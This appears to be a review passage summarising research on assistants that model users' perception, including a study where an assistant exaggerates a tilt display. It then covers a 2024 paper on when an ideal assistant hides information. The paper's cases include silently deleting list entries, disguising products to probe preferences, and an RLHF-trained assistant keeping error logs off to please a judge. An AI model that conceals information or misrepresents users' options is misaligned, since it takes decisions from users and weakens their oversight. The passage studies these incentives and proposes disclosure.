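The researchers tested the method on 12 people, each of whom did four tasks. The assistant had a fixed model of the user's limitations in the first two tasks and had to learn one in the last two.

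In the first task, participants identified handwritten digits as one more row of pixels appeared at each step. Choosing the most informative rows gave an average accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 71.7% for rows in random order. The gain was statistically significant but small. Revealing the rows from top to bottom was clearly slower.

The second task was a driving game in which the picture repeatedly froze for a quarter of a second. Players could tell the picture was out of date but steered as if it were current. The assistant replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of what the road looked like at that moment, and players stayed on the road much more of the time.

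In the third task, participants navigated a small grid using text messages about nearby objects. The researchers had left some objects off the participants' map, and the assistant correctly learned that messages about those objects were useless and stopped sending them. Participants then approached their goals faster than they did with no assistant or with one that assumed they knew every object. The assistant had found a real gap in what participants could understand from the messages, but the researchers had created that gap and had told the assistant which group of objects to consider. The assistant also had to pool data from several participants because one person's data were too noisy.

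The last task was a version of Lunar Lander, which the same researchers had used earlier to study mistaken beliefs about the controls. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, perhaps because they didn't notice a small tilt until too late. The assistant could rotate a tilt indicator on the screen, and it learned to exaggerate the tilt. If a player perceives only 70% of the tilt shown, for example, the indicator has to show about 14 degrees for the player to perceive a real tilt of 10. The amount of exaggeration varied between players, and they kept the craft more level with the exaggeration than without it.

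Practice may account for some of the improvement in the last two tasks, since people always used the learned assistant last. Reddy and colleagues argue against this because performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced. They also acknowledge that they couldn't measure what people believed, so the altered displays might have helped in some other way. They were able to measure beliefs in simulated users, who had to find their way around a house. The typical probability these users assigned to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%, and their success rate rose from 73% to 100%.

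The indicator exaggerated the tilt, which gave the player a more accurate idea of it. This works only while the assistant's model of the player is right. Someone who reads the indicator accurately would overestimate the tilt and correct too much. A learner that later infers a reward from these flights has to use the tilt on the screen as the player's percept, or it will conclude that he minds small tilts more than he does.

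### When a helpful assistant hides information

An *assistance game* models a person and a machine that act in the same world and share one reward, which only the person knows at the start. The machine has to learn the reward from what she does while helping her achieve it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an ideal assistant in such a game would ever hide anything from the person it serves.

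An action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person more information. One observation carries more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a full list of packages carries more information than a list with some entries deleted, because anyone with the full list could delete those entries.

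Sometimes the ideal assistant reveals errors. Suppose a program installs correctly half the time, and a person must then decide whether to run an experiment with it. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The ideal assistant shares her reward, so it switches the log on. An assistant trained by RLHF to please a trusting judge would leave it off.

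The ideal assistant may still hide information for three reasons. The first is that it knows something the user doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it deletes the incompatible ones from the list. She picks one that works, without realising the list is incomplete.

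This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send her messages freely. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. If she knows that the assistant's rule is to delete exactly the incompatible versions, she can also tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when information includes what she can infer from knowing the rule, there is always an ideal pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing. The judge with the clean log went wrong because she didn't know the assistant's rule. A person who knows it can keep her beliefs accurate on average even when the assistant does hide things, although she may be less certain.

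The second reason is to find out what the user wants. Suppose she strongly prefers one of two types of computer, one built around graphics chips and the other around ordinary processors. The assistant doesn't know which, and will have to choose for her later. Only computers with ordinary processors are available today, so her choice wouldn't show which type she prefers. The assistant can disguise one of them as the other type and see which she picks. She loses a little reward now but may gain more later.

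This is the most troubling of the three cases because the assistant gives her a false list of options, and the incentive to do so can remain even if the assistant is free to send her messages. The incentive disappears if she can send messages too, since she can then say what she prefers. In theory, she could also signal her preference through her choice between today's computers, but she and the assistant would need to have agreed on a code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues treat such a code as implausible for someone who just picks what she likes best.

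The third reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore give her the summary.

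The example relies on a questionable feature of the softmax rule. The manual identifies the better setting as clearly as the summary does, yet the rule predicts many more mistakes when the difference is small. A real user who had read the manual might pick the better setting every time. Emmons and colleagues give a more plausible reason for mistakes, that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the example's numbers don't come from that. They leave tests with human subjects and other models of human choice to future work.

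In a simulation, a person chose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The person could see the first number for every product, and the assistant could see the second for some of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When it saw none of the second numbers, each product it hid made the result worse. The more of them it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the person.

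Even when an assistant means well, a user can't tell from a missing item on a screen whether the assistant was saving her trouble or taking a decision away from her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could say when they are hiding something and let the user override it. A line under the list of versions reading "seven incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would do both. It would also give a learner better evidence, because a user who presses the button and installs a hidden version has shown that she knew about it and wanted it.
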